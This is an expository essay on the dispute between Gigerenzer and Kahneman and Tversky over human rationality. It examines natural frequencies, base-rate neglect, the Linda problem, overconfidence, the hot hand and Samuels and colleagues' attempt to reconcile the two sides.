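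Natural frequencies raise the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points on average, but the gain varies a good deal between studies. In Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, the share rose from 20% to 36% in a sample of mostly future mathematics teachers. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021) found a larger increase, from 6% to 42%. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), hardly anyone understood the results as percentages, while almost 30% understood them as frequencies. Even with natural frequencies, most people still get the answer wrong.

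### Why counts help

Gigerenzer, Cosmides and Tooby offered an evolutionary explanation. Our ancestors met events one at a time, not as percentages, and could remember that, say, 3 hunts out of 20 had succeeded. If natural selection gave people mechanisms for learning from such experience, those mechanisms should work on counts. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared the mind to a calculator designed for Arabic numerals. The calculator would fail if someone entered Roman numerals, but that would not show that it couldn't do arithmetic.

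Kahneman and Tversky had explained why counts help with problems like Linda's, and other psychologists developed their explanation into the "nested sets" account. In the medical problem, the one ill person is among the 51 who test positive, and those 51 are among the 1,000. Percentages hide this, because 5% of the healthy people and 100% of the ill people are shares of different groups. On this account, people need no special mechanism for counts, and anything else that makes the groups visible should help too.

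Gigerenzer also gives a simpler reason, that calculating with natural frequencies takes fewer steps. This reason does not depend on evolution, since a calculation with fewer steps would be easier for almost any mind. Fenwick and colleagues note that he and Hoffrage also regard the relations between groups as part of their own theory. The accounts therefore overlap, and we would expect higher scores with counts under all of them.

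Diagrams are a better test of why counts help. In McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis, adding a visual aid to a problem with probabilities raised the success rate from 4% to 26%, slightly above the rate for counts alone. Counts with a visual aid reached 47%. The benefit of a visual aid is easy to understand if people need to see the groups. On the evolutionary account, a picture should help most when it shows separate, countable things. But when Miroslav Sirota and his colleagues made the people in their diagrams look more realistic, they found no sign that this helped.

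In a separate study, Sirota's team trained some students with frequencies and others with chances, using diagrams for both. Afterwards, 64 to 74% solved the problems, and the two wordings worked about equally well. Another group of researchers asked for the probability that a woman both has breast cancer and tests positive. People often did better on this question with probabilities than with frequencies, because some of the displays already contained the answer as a probability, while people given counts had to work it out. This reversal should not occur if people handle counts better in general.

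Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that frequencies helped mainly those who were good with numbers. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer, in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, likewise report that differences in how people think predict their success. These findings count against the idea of an evolved mechanism that works automatically on counts, since such a mechanism should also help people who are bad at mathematics. The psychologist Gary Brase replies that people need some skill to turn a written problem into a form the mechanism can use. That may be true, but the mechanism explains less of people's success if they need training or talent before it can work.

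The best evidence for Gigerenzer's side comes from children. When he and his colleagues showed natural frequencies as rows of icons, most fourth-graders found the exact answer, and so did most of the children with dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with numbers. But the icons show which people belong to which group as well as how many there are, so a supporter of nested sets can explain the result equally well.

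On balance, the nested sets account and Gigerenzer's point about easier arithmetic together fit the evidence better than the evolutionary account. The evolutionary account may still be true, but so far it is not needed to explain the experimental results.

### Learning from cases, and from school

Real experience doesn't always stop people from neglecting base rates, though it should work even better than counts if counts work because they resemble experience. In 1988 Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower asked people to diagnose 250 imaginary patients, one at a time, and told them the right answer after each one. One of the two possible diseases was three times as common as the other. One symptom was three times as likely in patients with the rare disease as in patients with the common one, so patients with that symptom were equally likely to have either disease. After all 250 cases, participants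 still thought that someone with this symptom was more likely to have the rare disease.

Kahneman and Tversky used this study against Gigerenzer in 1996, because the participants had seen the cases themselves and still neglected the base rate. But the patients usually had other symptoms too. A participant who took the question to be about someone with only this symptom may have had good reason to favour the rare disease, since the absence of a symptom is also evidence. The study shows that experience does not guarantee the right answer, but it is less clear that everyone who answered wrongly was neglecting the base rate.

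Studies that let people draw the sample themselves have had mixed results. Gigerenzer and two colleagues repeated the engineer and lawyer study in 1988, but let participants draw the descriptions from an urn. The participants' answers followed the base rate much more closely, perhaps because they no longer had to take the experimenter's word that the draw was random. Kahneman and Tversky answered that random sampling was no "panacea". Gigerenzer replied that he had never claimed that all frequency judgments were correct and had proposed models of when they would fail.

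Learning from experience and solving written problems may also require different skills. Experiments by Armstrong and Spaniol (2017) and by Schulze and Hertwig (2021) support the view that people can draw good conclusions from cases they have seen, yet fail when they read a summary of the same information. This limits what we can infer from the Harvard problem about a doctor's everyday judgments. But doctors have to read summaries too, because no single doctor sees enough cases of a rare disease to learn its frequency. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* cites a study in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists failed a problem about breast cancer screening.

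Weber and colleagues suggest one reason why natural frequencies do not help more. They asked 180 students to write down their calculations. In about half of the problems that gave frequencies, the students converted them into probabilities. Only 9% of these solutions were correct, compared with 61% when students kept the frequencies. Weber and colleagues attribute the conversions to habit, since German schools mostly teach pupils to calculate with probabilities. The students chose their own method, so those who kept the frequencies may have understood the problem better. But if Weber and colleagues are right, some people fail because they use the method they learned at school.

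Natural frequencies also become harder to use in more complicated problems. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students a problem about a single test and another about two positive tests in a row. They compared frequencies with odds and likelihood ratios, the form of Bayes' rule used for the cab. For a single test, 36.2% succeeded with frequencies and 21.6% with odds, but for two tests, only 4.9% succeeded with frequencies and 10.6% with odds. To account for the second test, students using odds only had to multiply by the likelihood ratio again, while those using frequencies had to divide each group a second time.

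Training makes a much larger difference than wording alone. Fenwick and colleagues describe a study by Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer in which hardly anyone could solve the problems before training. After learning to put probabilities into Bayes' rule, about 60% could, but only about 20% still could five weeks later. Among people who learned to draw natural frequencies as trees or grids, 75 to 90% could solve the problems after training, and they mostly kept the skill. When the experimenters offered a reward, however, about 70% of those who had learned the rule still succeeded, and some said they had practised.

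*Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods among South Korean medical students. About 86% succeeded after either kind of training, and students who already knew the formula often did as well or better with it. This is good evidence that most medical students can learn the calculation. It does not justify the answers people give without training, and a patient with a frightening test result usually has to rely on a doctor who may never have had that training.

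## Gigerenzer against Kahneman and Tversky on which norms apply

The disputes over Linda and the taxicab were partly about ambiguous words and missing information, which a better experiment can fix. But Gigerenzer also objects to how Kahneman and Tversky choose their norms and explain their results. He argues that the laws of probability do not apply to judgments about single events, that Kahneman and Tversky impose norms without considering what a problem is about, and that the heuristics they propose are too vague to explain anything. They answered him in 1996 in *Psychological Review*, which printed his reply alongside.

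### Does a single event have a probability?

In *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, Gigerenzer (1991) starts from a disagreement among statisticians. Frequentists hold that a probability is how often something happens in a long series of cases. The share of women over 60 who have breast cancer is a probability in this sense, but the chance that one particular woman has it is not. The frequentist Richard von Mises wrote that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us". Linda is one woman, so on this view judgments about her cannot violate the conjunction rule.

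Subjectivists, the frequentists' main opponents, treat a probability as a person's degree of belief, which can be about any event. Gigerenzer cites the subjectivist Bruno de Finetti, who held that no experience can prove such a belief right or wrong. But de Finetti required a person's degrees of belief to be consistent with one another, and the popular answer about Linda violates that requirement.

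Suppose a man gives "bank teller" a 20% chance and "feminist bank teller" a 30% chance. He should think it fair to buy a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and to sell a ticket for $20 that pays $100 if she is a bank teller. If he makes both trades, he is $10 down. If she is a feminist bank teller, the two $100 payouts cancel. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, he loses another $100. If she is not a bank teller, neither ticket pays. He therefore loses at least $10 in every case. So Gigerenzer's objection protects the popular answer only if we side with the frequentists.

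Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of "normative agnosticism" for declining to say that any answer to a question about the probability of a single event is right or wrong. They added that most people do not share the frequentists' reluctance, and would call it a mistake to say that a given person is more likely to die within a week than within a year.

Gigerenzer replied that people who sometimes follow the conjunction rule need not always do so. If a patient is close to death, a sensible person may say that he is more likely to die within a week than within a year, taking "within a year" to mean the rest of the year after that week. This is a good point about meaning, but it is not an exception to the rule, because the rule does not apply when neither period contains the other.

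Gigerenzer also found it odd that Kahneman and Tversky appealed to ordinary people's intuitions to show that ordinary people make errors, and he warned them that they were getting close to Cohen's position. But they can derive the conjunction rule without appealing to anyone's intuitions. They need those intuitions only to show that people find probability statements about single events meaningful.

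The objection would not cover most of the findings even if it were sound. Kahneman and Tversky said that only 2 of the 12 biases in their best-known article, from 1974, concerned the probability of a single event. Gigerenzer counted 5 out of 13.

### Norms without content

Gigerenzer's complaint about the taxicab problem extends to Kahneman and Tversky's approach in general. He thinks they pick a rule first and then add a story to it. They protested that he had misread them as saying that heuristics operate regardless of content. They were right about that, since how much Linda resembles a feminist depends entirely on her description. But his complaint was about the norms, and he says they never answered it.

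Gigerenzer's best examples come from studies of how wording affects people's choices. *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (Gigerenzer 2018) describes a doctor who can tell a patient either that 90% of people are alive five years after an operation or that 10% are dead. More patients agree to treatment when they hear the first version. Kahneman and Tversky count this as irrational because the two statements are logically equivalent. But the patient needs to know how many people survive *without* the operation, and neither statement includes that number. In one set of experiments, when fewer patients survived without surgery than with it, 80 to 94% of speakers chose to describe the outcome in terms of survival, so a patient who finds that wording encouraging is responding to real information.

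Gigerenzer gives a similar explanation for people's answers to a famous problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. Participants choose between a programme that will save 200 people and one that has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most choose the first. When the experimenters say instead that 400 people will die under the first programme, most prefer the gamble. The description of the gamble includes all its outcomes, but the description of the first programme gives only the number saved or the number who die, so participants may take "200 will be saved" to mean "at least 200". In several studies, the effect of the wording disappeared when the experimenters gave both numbers.

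This does not seem to be the whole explanation. In 2016 Christina Chick, Valerie Reyna and Jonathan Corbin taught participants, with examples and quizzes, that the unstated part was the remainder, and the wording still affected their choices. Even so, Gigerenzer is right that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same choice only if the listener learns the same thing from each.

### Is "representativeness" an explanation?

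Kahneman and Tversky say that people neglect base rates because they judge by representativeness, or resemblance. Some experiments have found the opposite error, in which people give base rates too much weight. Gigerenzer complains that a researcher can explain this just as easily by saying that people start from the base rate and adjust too little. He compares such explanations to Molière's joke that opium makes people sleepy because of its power to induce sleep.

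Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness "can be assessed experimentally" and so needs no definition in advance. In the Linda study, rankings by resemblance had closely matched rankings by probability. The rankings might have differed, and that would have counted against the explanation. Gigerenzer accepts that research can begin with such measurements, but he wants a model of how people judge resemblance and when they rely on it.

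His own group showed that measurements can also provide evidence against a heuristic. In 1973 Tversky and Kahneman asked whether letters such as K appear more often as the first or the third letter of a word. Most people wrongly said the first. They attributed the error to "availability", meaning that words beginning with K come to mind more easily. Peter Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer repeated the study with all the consonants and measured how many words people could produce and how quickly the first one came. Neither measure predicted participants' judgments of frequency.

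If that test counts against availability, availability is not compatible with every possible result. The charge of vagueness is stronger against the heuristics as a group, because without a rule for which one people will use and when, a researcher can wait for the result and then choose a heuristic that fits it.

### Are people overconfident?

In a typical study of overconfidence, a participant says which of two cities, such as Hyderabad and Islamabad, has more inhabitants, and how sure he is, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Gigerenzer argues that people who say 100% but are right only 80% of the time do not violate probability theory, because each confidence rating concerns a single answer, while the 80% is a frequency. He and his colleagues therefore also asked participants, after every 50 questions, how many they thought they had got right.

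| | 80 participants | 97 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence in single answers | 67% | 72% |
| Participants' estimate of their share of correct answers | 52% | 52% |
| Actual share of correct answers | about 53% | 56% |

The estimates in the second row are very good, but they do not fit the confidence in the first row. In probability theory, a person should expect his number of correct answers to equal the sum of his probabilities for the single answers. Someone who is on average 67% sure of 50 answers should expect to get 33 or 34 right, and these participants expected 26. De Finetti would have called that inconsistent. A participant who acted on his confidence by paying 67 cents per question for a ticket worth a dollar if his answer was right would lose about 14 cents a ticket on average.

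Gigerenzer cites work by May in support of his results, but one of May's studies shows that people can also misjudge how often they are right. Participants got 72% of the questions right. Their average confidence in single answers was 81%, nine points too high, and their estimate of the share they had got right overall was 63%, nine points too low. Gigerenzer's theory allows for this, since it predicts underestimates under some conditions, but the study shows that people's estimates of frequency are not reliable in general.

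Gigerenzer has a second explanation, which does not depend on any view about single events. People use clues to answer quiz questions. Asked whether New York or Rome is further south, most people think of the weather and say Rome, but the answer is New York. Climate is usually a good guide to latitude, so it is reasonable to be fairly confident, but quiz writers favor questions with surprising answers. If experimenters instead draw the questions at random, for example from all the large cities in a region, the clues should work about as often as people expect.

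When Gigerenzer's group used representative questions, average confidence no longer exceeded the share of correct answers. In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson analysed 130 studies and found hardly any such overconfidence when the questions were representative.

Random sampling did not always remove overconfidence, however. In 1992 Dale Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and asked, among other things, which state had the higher high school graduation rate. Participants were right about half the time, no better than guessing, but their average confidence was about two-thirds. Kahneman and Tversky thought difficulty mattered most, with people tending to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The choice of questions explains much of the classic result, but people can still be overconfident about a fair sample of questions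 when their clues are poor.

A person whose average confidence is right can still be wrong too often when he says "100%". Gigerenzer attributes most of this to random error. If people's stated confidence fluctuates, the answers they rate at 100% will include many for which their rating happened to be too high. When researchers look instead at the questions that participants always got right, average confidence is only about 90%, which looks like underconfidence. So the pattern does not show that people tend to be overconfident. It still matters to anyone who relies on them, because a doctor who says she is certain and is wrong one time in five will mislead her patients, whatever the cause.

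### A simple rule that beats a complicated one

Gigerenzer proposes judging a heuristic by how well it works in the environment where people use it, a standard he calls ecological rationality. His best-known example is take-the-best, which he developed with Daniel Goldstein. To decide which of two cities is larger, a person first considers the most reliable clue, such as whether either is the national capital. If only one is, the person chooses it and stops. Otherwise they move on to the next clue, such as whether either has a football team in the top league, and continue until a clue separates the two cities.

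In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, using 20 data sets on subjects such as city populations and house prices. Multiple regression is a standard statistical method that weights every clue and adds up the results. The table shows how often each method picked the right item of a pair.

| | Cases used to set up the method | New cases |
|---|---|---|
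| Take-the-best | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 77% | 68% |

Regression fit the cases it already had better than take-the-best did, but it was worse at predicting new ones. Regression estimates a weight for every clue, and when there are few cases, some of those weights will reflect accidents of the sample. Take-the-best is less affected by these accidents because it only puts the clues in order. It also loses nothing by ignoring later clues if the earlier ones are important enough. Suppose the correct weights for four clues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The last three add up to 7, so they can't outweigh the first, and a person who added up all four would make the same choice as one who stopped at the first clue that distinguished the cities. With a large sample, or clues of more equal importance, the advantage can disappear.

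The comparison shows that using more information doesn't always give better answers. This is consistent with probability theory, which explains why regression does badly with small samples. A heuristic that fails in another environment can still be criticized for it, because Gigerenzer's standard requires us to check each environment separately.

He applies the same standard to coin tosses. Most people think a fair coin is more likely to produce heads, heads, tails (HHT) than three heads in a row (HHH). In exactly three tosses, the two are equally likely. But of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses, 4 contain HHT and only 3 contain HHH. The two strings occur equally often on average, but occurrences of HHH tend to cluster because they can overlap, as in HHHH, which contains HHH twice. A person who watches more than three tosses is therefore more likely to see HHT at least once than HHH.

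People may have learned this from experience, but that does not make their answers right in every experiment. In 1972 Kahneman and Tversky asked about the exact order of births in families of six children. The question did not involve a longer series of births, and Gigerenzer agrees that the intuition is a fallacy in such cases.

### The hot hand

The researchers themselves missed a similar subtlety when they studied the "hot hand", the belief among basketball players and fans that a player who has just made several shots is temporarily more likely to make the next. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky called this an illusion. Their strongest evidence came from 26 players at Cornell University who each took 100 undefended shots. They assumed that, without a hot hand, a player who normally made half his shots would also make about half of those that followed three hits. The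 results for all but one player fitted this assumption, and writers on behavioural economics later cited coaches' refusal to accept the finding as a sign of how persistent such illusions are.

Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo found that the assumption was wrong. Their point is easiest to see with three tosses of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, we look only at the tosses that come straight after a head and calculate what share of them are heads.

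| Sequence | Tosses that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | H, H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| THT | T | 0 |
| TTH | none | – |
| TTT | none | – |

The six sequences that give a share are equally likely, so the average share is 2½ ÷ 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Yet the coin is fair, and four of the eight tosses in the middle column are heads. The average share is lower because each sequence counts once, however many tosses it contributes. For example, HHH contributes two heads but counts no more than HTH, which contributes one tail.

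Gilovich and colleagues had likewise worked out the share of shots each player made after a streak. The effect is smaller in 100 shots than in three tosses, but a player with no hot hand should still, on average, score below his usual rate after a streak. A player who keeps up his usual rate therefore shows some evidence of a hot hand. Gigerenzer reports that when Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the players' success rate rose by 11 percentage points after a streak, about the gap between an average three-point shooter in the NBA and the best.

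So the experts had the wrong norm, and the coaches were right that the hot hand exists. This is the clearest success for the view that researchers should check their norms before accusing people of a fallacy. But Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the mistake by using probability theory more carefully, without having to limit where it applies. Their result also leaves open whether fans exaggerate the effect.

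### Do people who understand a problem better accept the norm?

If experts can choose the wrong norm, it would help to have a way to check their choice. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky suggested testing whether people who understand a rule better are more willing to follow it. They tried this on the principle from decision theory that we should ignore any outcome that would be the same whichever option we chose. Participants read an argument for the principle and one against it. They found the argument against it at least as convincing, and did not tend to change their choices to fit the principle.

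Stanovich and West (1999), in *Discrepancies Between Normative and Descriptive Models of Decision Making*, applied this test to several of the standard problems, both by comparing people and by experiment. In related work with about 180 students, they compared correct answers with scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test. The correlation was 0.39 for Wason's selection task, 0.35 for a set of statistical problems, and 0.47 for judging whether an argument was valid when its conclusion was hard to believe or suspiciously easy to believe. (A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.)

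These correlations are moderate, but they all support the textbook norms. If turning over E and 4 were the better answer, abler students would have to be worse at finding it, which would be strange. Students who did well on one problem also tended to do well on others. That counts against a defence like Cohen's if it treats the errors as passing lapses, because random lapses on different problems should be uncorrelated.

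Other results were less favourable to the norms. Overconfidence was almost unrelated to test scores. On the taxicab problem and a version of the Harvard medical problem, students who gave the common "wrong" answers had higher test scores than those whose answers were close to the one that follows from Bayes' rule. Explaining the usual solution did not shift answers strongly towards it.

This apparent evidence against using Bayes' rule in the medical problem is misleading. The students were told exactly what a false positive was and that the experimenters had chosen the person tested at random, which removes the usual excuses for answering 95% when the right answer is 2%. The scoring may partly explain the result, since it counted any answer below 10% as correct. That would have included answers from students who ignored the test result and repeated the base rate of 0.1%.

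This supports an objection in *Normative and prescriptive implications of individual differences* (2000), a published comment on their research, that we justify norms by analysis, not by consensus. Hardman (2001), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, also finds little evidence that the test can decide between rival norms. Students with high scores may simply be better at guessing what an examiner wants, in which case their answers are evidence of the intended reading of the question, not of whether the norm is right. The correlations are still some evidence, especially where nobody has a decisive argument, but a calculation that everyone can check should outweigh them.

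### The "bias bias"

By 2018 Gigerenzer was accusing the researchers of a "bias bias", a tendency to see systematic biases where there is only random error, or no verifiable error at all. His examples include the hot hand and a study in which 39 students estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. The students seemed to overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones, but random error produces this pattern by itself, through regression to the mean. When Hertwig and his colleagues repeated the study and analyzed the results starting from the estimates instead of the true figures, the bias appeared to run the other way.

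Gigerenzer is particularly concerned about an argument for "nudges", policies that steer people's choices without forbidding anything. As he describes it, supporters claim that people are systematically biased, that education can hardly help, and that the biases are harmful. He disputes the claim about education by pointing to a group of gynaecologists, most of whom failed the screening problem before training and 87% of whom could solve it afterwards.

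For evidence on whether inconsistency harms people, Gigerenzer relies on a literature search he did with Hal Arkes and Hertwig. Over 100 studies had reported people with circular preferences, like those of Davidson's man with the three houses. In theory, a trader could exploit such a person repeatedly by selling him each option in turn for a small fee. None of the studies showed that this had happened to anyone. The search also found little or no evidence that breaking other rules of consistency made people poorer, less healthy or less happy.

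Gigerenzer concedes that a lack of evidence that inconsistency harms people does not show that it is harmless. Most of these experiments looked for inconsistencies, and none tracked how participants managed their money afterward. The search for harm also concerned violations of consistency rules, whereas a patient who believes that a positive test means a 95% chance of disease has a false belief about his own health, and may agree to treatment because of it.

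Polonioli (2015), in *Towards a Theory of Adaptive Rationality?*, had already examined the broader claim that people do well by the standard of their own goals. He agrees with Gigerenzer's side that psychologists should judge people by whether they achieve what they want, and not only by formal rules. But he presents considerable evidence that people often fail by that standard too, in looking after their own interests and in forming accurate beliefs. He concludes that the optimists have not reconciled their view with this evidence.

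## How much of the disagreement was real

In their 2002 paper on ending the rationality wars, Samuels and colleagues argue that Kahneman and Tversky hardly disagree with their critics in evolutionary psychology about how rational people are. These critics, such as Cosmides and Tooby, hold that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, each shaped by natural selection for a particular kind of problem. Samuels and colleagues count Gigerenzer among these critics.

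### Core claims and rhetoric

Samuels and colleagues first sort each side's writing into core claims and rhetoric. A core claim is central to a side's research, has at least plausible support from its experiments, and is something its members still say when they are being careful. Rhetoric consists of peripheral claims that go beyond the evidence and that members typically do not defend when they are being careful.

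| | Core claims | Rhetoric |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics and biases | On many problems about probability, people's judgments break the appropriate norms. Heuristics explain many of these errors. | People without training have only faulty heuristics to rely on. |
| Evolutionary psychology | On many problems about probability, people's judgments do not break the norms. Mechanisms that natural selection designed explain many of these successes. | The mechanisms are so good that nobody need worry about systematic irrationality. |

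The core claims are compatible because each is about *many* problems, not all, and a person can misjudge many problems while judging many others well. But the rhetoric does conflict. Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, a supporter of Kahneman and Tversky, called humans "uniformly probability-blind", while Gigerenzer wrote that "we need not necessarily worry about human rationality".

Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1973 that people "do not appear to follow the calculus of chance" and rely on heuristics instead, which sounds like a claim about every judgment. But they later said that using such a heuristic "does not preclude the use of other procedures". In 1996 they complained that Gigerenzer overstated his case by leaving out words like "some" and "often". Samuels and colleagues think Kahneman and Tversky had the same habit.

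This way of sorting makes agreement too easy to find. If a claim counts as core only when the evidence plausibly supports it and careful people will defend it, two core claims will seldom contradict each other, whatever the two sides believe. The word "many" also hides a possible disagreement. Someone who makes 1,000 judgments a day might get 100 or 900 of them wrong, and in either case he makes many errors and many correct judgments. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, quotes the economist Richard Thaler, who said in 1991 that "mental illusions should be considered the rule rather than the exception". Thaler may well have meant this claim about frequency literally. The experiments cannot settle how often people go wrong, because psychologists mostly chose the problems to produce errors or to remove them.

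### Two things to judge and four standards

Samuels and colleagues next ask what each side is judging. It could be people's answers or the mental mechanisms that produce them. These can come apart, since a stopped clock shows the right time twice a day. They then distinguish four standards:

- **The Standard Picture.** An answer is good if it agrees with logic, probability theory and decision theory, and a mechanism is good if it produces such answers.
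- **Accuracy in the actual domain.** This is how often people are right about everything the mechanism handles in their present surroundings.
- **Accuracy in the proper domain.** This is how often they are right about the things the mechanism evolved to handle.
- **Optimality.** A mechanism is optimal if no other would do better under the same constraints.

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber introduced the distinction between proper and actual domains. For the toad that filled itself with metal pellets, insects belong to both domains, but the pellets belong only to the actual domain.

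There are two things to judge and four standards to judge them by, which gives eight combinations, but one is empty because only a mechanism can be optimal in this sense. Samuels and colleagues look for a dispute about the extent of human rationality in each of the other seven and find none.

### Answers and the Standard Picture

Gigerenzer wrote in 1991 that most so-called errors are not violations of probability theory, so the two sides seem to disagree about whether people's answers meet the Standard Picture. Samuels and colleagues reply by citing research from Gigerenzer's own side. Cosmides and Tooby say that good statistical reasoning "reappears" when people get counts instead of percentages. They measure this improvement by Bayes' rule, as Kahneman and Tversky would, which implies that people did worse by the same rule when they got percentages.

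Gigerenzer's efforts at reform also assume that people make errors. He teaches doctors to turn probabilities into counts so that they will interpret tests more accurately. As Samuels and colleagues argue, he could not improve the doctors' answers if nothing had been wrong with them.

This argument works well for the medical problem. A doctor who tells a patient that she is 95% likely to be ill, when the right figure is 2%, has misinformed her. Gigerenzer does not deny this, and wrote in 2024 that "no one disputes that poor decision-making occurs".

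The argument works less well for the Linda problem, because a new wording can also change how people interpret the question. Suppose a form asks for "date" and half the people write today's date instead of their date of birth. A clearer form will get more of the answers the office wants, but the people who wrote today's date weren't mistaken about when they were born. So an improvement in the answers doesn't show whether people had reasoned badly or the question was unclear. Critics and defenders have to settle that separately for each experiment.

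Kahneman and Tversky agree with their critics on two points. They often say that heuristics give right answers, and they themselves reported that people reason better when problems are stated in counts.

### Mechanisms and the Standard Picture

Cosmides and Tooby present their work as a challenge to the view that no mechanism in the mind follows the rules of probability. They propose a mechanism that does follow them, but it takes only frequencies as input.

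Samuels and colleagues point out that a mechanism that works only on frequencies cannot explain people's errors with percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's calculator would give no answer to a sum in Roman numerals, but people do answer problems in percentages, and many make the same mistake. For example, they tend to neglect the base rate rather than give it too much weight. Some other mechanism must produce these answers, and by the Standard Picture it is a bad one. It could easily be one of Kahneman and Tversky's heuristics. Evolutionary psychologists accept that the mind has other mechanisms for reasoning, but in 2002 they had no detailed theory of the ones that cause errors.

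Samuels and colleagues found no passage in which Kahneman, Tversky or their followers explicitly deny that people also have sound mechanisms for reasoning about probability. Kahneman and Tversky compared the mind to a flexible computer program with many useful subroutines, and Tooby and Cosmides later used almost the same comparison.

This shows that the two sides could agree about mechanisms, but they still disagree about why counts help. Samuels and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is contentious. But this dispute is about how the mind works, and either side could be right without people being any more or less rational.

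### Accuracy and good design

Both sides think that people have some mechanisms that are accurate in the actual domain and some that are not. Evolutionary psychologists expect people to do well in the proper domain, meaning the problems that human minds evolved to solve. Kahneman and Tversky's side does not study those problems, so it has said nothing about how well people do on them. Samuels and colleagues fairly count this silence as the absence of a dispute, though it does not show that the two sides agree.

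Gigerenzer introduces the idea of optimality by comparing reasoning with vision. The psychologist Richard Gregory held that even the best-designed visual system will produce illusions, and Gigerenzer suggests that an efficient reasoning system will likewise have biases. Kahneman and Tversky can accept this, since a mechanism can be the best available and still make regular errors.

Samuels and colleagues add that our mechanisms can't all be optimal in the actual domain, because then we could not improve them. Gigerenzer's reforms don't show this, because they change how information is presented, not the mechanisms that process it. Giving a doctor counts instead of percentages helps the mind she already has, just as a reading lamp helps people read without showing that their eyes are badly designed. But the settlement doesn't depend on this point, because even optimal mechanisms can have biases.

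### The disagreements they accept

Samuels and colleagues list three remaining disputes. The two sides disagree about how to apply probability theory to particular problems, such as the one about engineers and lawyers, and whether it gives a single right answer. They also disagree about whether heuristics like representativeness are too vague to explain anything, and whether the probability of a single event means anything.

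The paper discusses only the dispute over single events at length. If frequentists are right, the question "What is the probability that Linda is a bank teller?" is incomplete, like "Is Linda taller than?" The proper response would be "Huh?", so anyone who gave a number would still be making a mistake, though a different one.

If questions about the probability of single events are nonsense, one could blame the experimenter for making people answer them. Samuels and colleagues reply that people also talk about such probabilities outside the laboratory, where nobody makes them. And if people thought a question was nonsense, their answers should be more or less random. For example, it would be very surprising if everyone who had to answer "Is Linda taller than?" said yes.

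Gigerenzer could explain why so many people give the same answer by calling the question ambiguous instead of meaningless. He does this in 2024, saying that people may take "probable" in an everyday sense such as "plausible". But his defence of their answers then depends on what they took the question to mean, which experimenters can test, rather than on a theory of probability.

### Arguments the settlement does not touch

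The settlement applies only to people who already agree that experiments can reveal errors in reasoning. Samuels and colleagues grant at the start that some of the answers are mistaken. Cohen would accept that, but he denied that any experiment could show a defect in people's competence. If he were included, the dispute about mechanisms and the Standard Picture would be real. Dennett would object to an even earlier step, the claim that participants have beliefs and draw irrational conclusions from them.

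Kahneman and Gigerenzer both assume that their experiments could count as evidence about whether people are rational, so agreement between them is no evidence against Cohen or Dennett. Evolutionary psychologists, however, reject the argument that natural selection guarantees good reasoning. They expect the mechanisms it produced to fail when information comes in an unfamiliar form.

### Agreeing on the facts but not on the standard

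Gigerenzer complains that the three philosophers "missed the very point". He says they asked only how far people depart from the rules of logic and probability, while he thinks the dispute was about what should count as rational.

This criticism is partly unfair, since two of the three disagreements that Samuels and colleagues accept are about norms. But they treat these as secondary. For each standard, they ask whether the two sides would rate people the same way, which cannot reveal a dispute about which standard matters. Two people may agree that a car is slow, cheap and reliable and still disagree about whether it is a good car.

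How much this matters depends on how often the standards conflict. Gigerenzer accepts the usual norms for what the statistician Leonard Savage called "small worlds", such as roulette, in which a person knows everything that could happen and what would follow from each choice. Launching a new product doesn't qualify, because something may happen that nobody has thought of. In other cases a best choice exists but nobody can work it out. A salesman looking for the shortest round trip through 10 towns has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 61 towns there are more routes than atoms in the universe. In both situations, Gigerenzer would judge a method by how well it works.

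He concludes that ecological rationality "is not truly at war with logical rationality". This seems right for the medical problem, a small world that Gigerenzer himself solves by the usual calculation. The difficulty of foreseeing everything doesn't justify the popular answer about Linda either, because the conjunction rule also holds in large worlds. A company can't foresee everything that may happen to its new product, but it knows that the product cannot sell well *and* win a prize without selling well. The choice of standard matters more for decisions like whether to launch the product, and few of the famous experiments were about decisions of that kind.

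### What Kahneman thought about norms and theories

Kahneman's views were less extreme than the rhetoric. Starmer and Sugden (2025), in *What Daniel Kahneman thought about economics*, reconstruct them from his writings, interviews and conversations with them. He thought intuitive judgments need no correction "when all goes smoothly, which is most of the time". This supports the claim that the two sides hardly disagree about how well people usually manage.

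Kahneman did not give up his norms, however. In 2014 the interviewer Catherine Herfeld asked him about expected utility theory, which tells people to choose the option with the highest average value, weighting each outcome by its probability. Kahneman said he and Tversky "never changed our mind, really, about the normative appeal of utility theory", although he thought it "completely impossible psychologically" for people to meet its requirements. He added that he had never been very interested in normative theory, and that Tversky was the decision theorist. According to Starmer and Sugden, he regarded clear standards of correctness as useful tools for finding intuitive judgments to study. This may help explain why the two sides talked past each other, since Gigerenzer thought the standards were the main issue.

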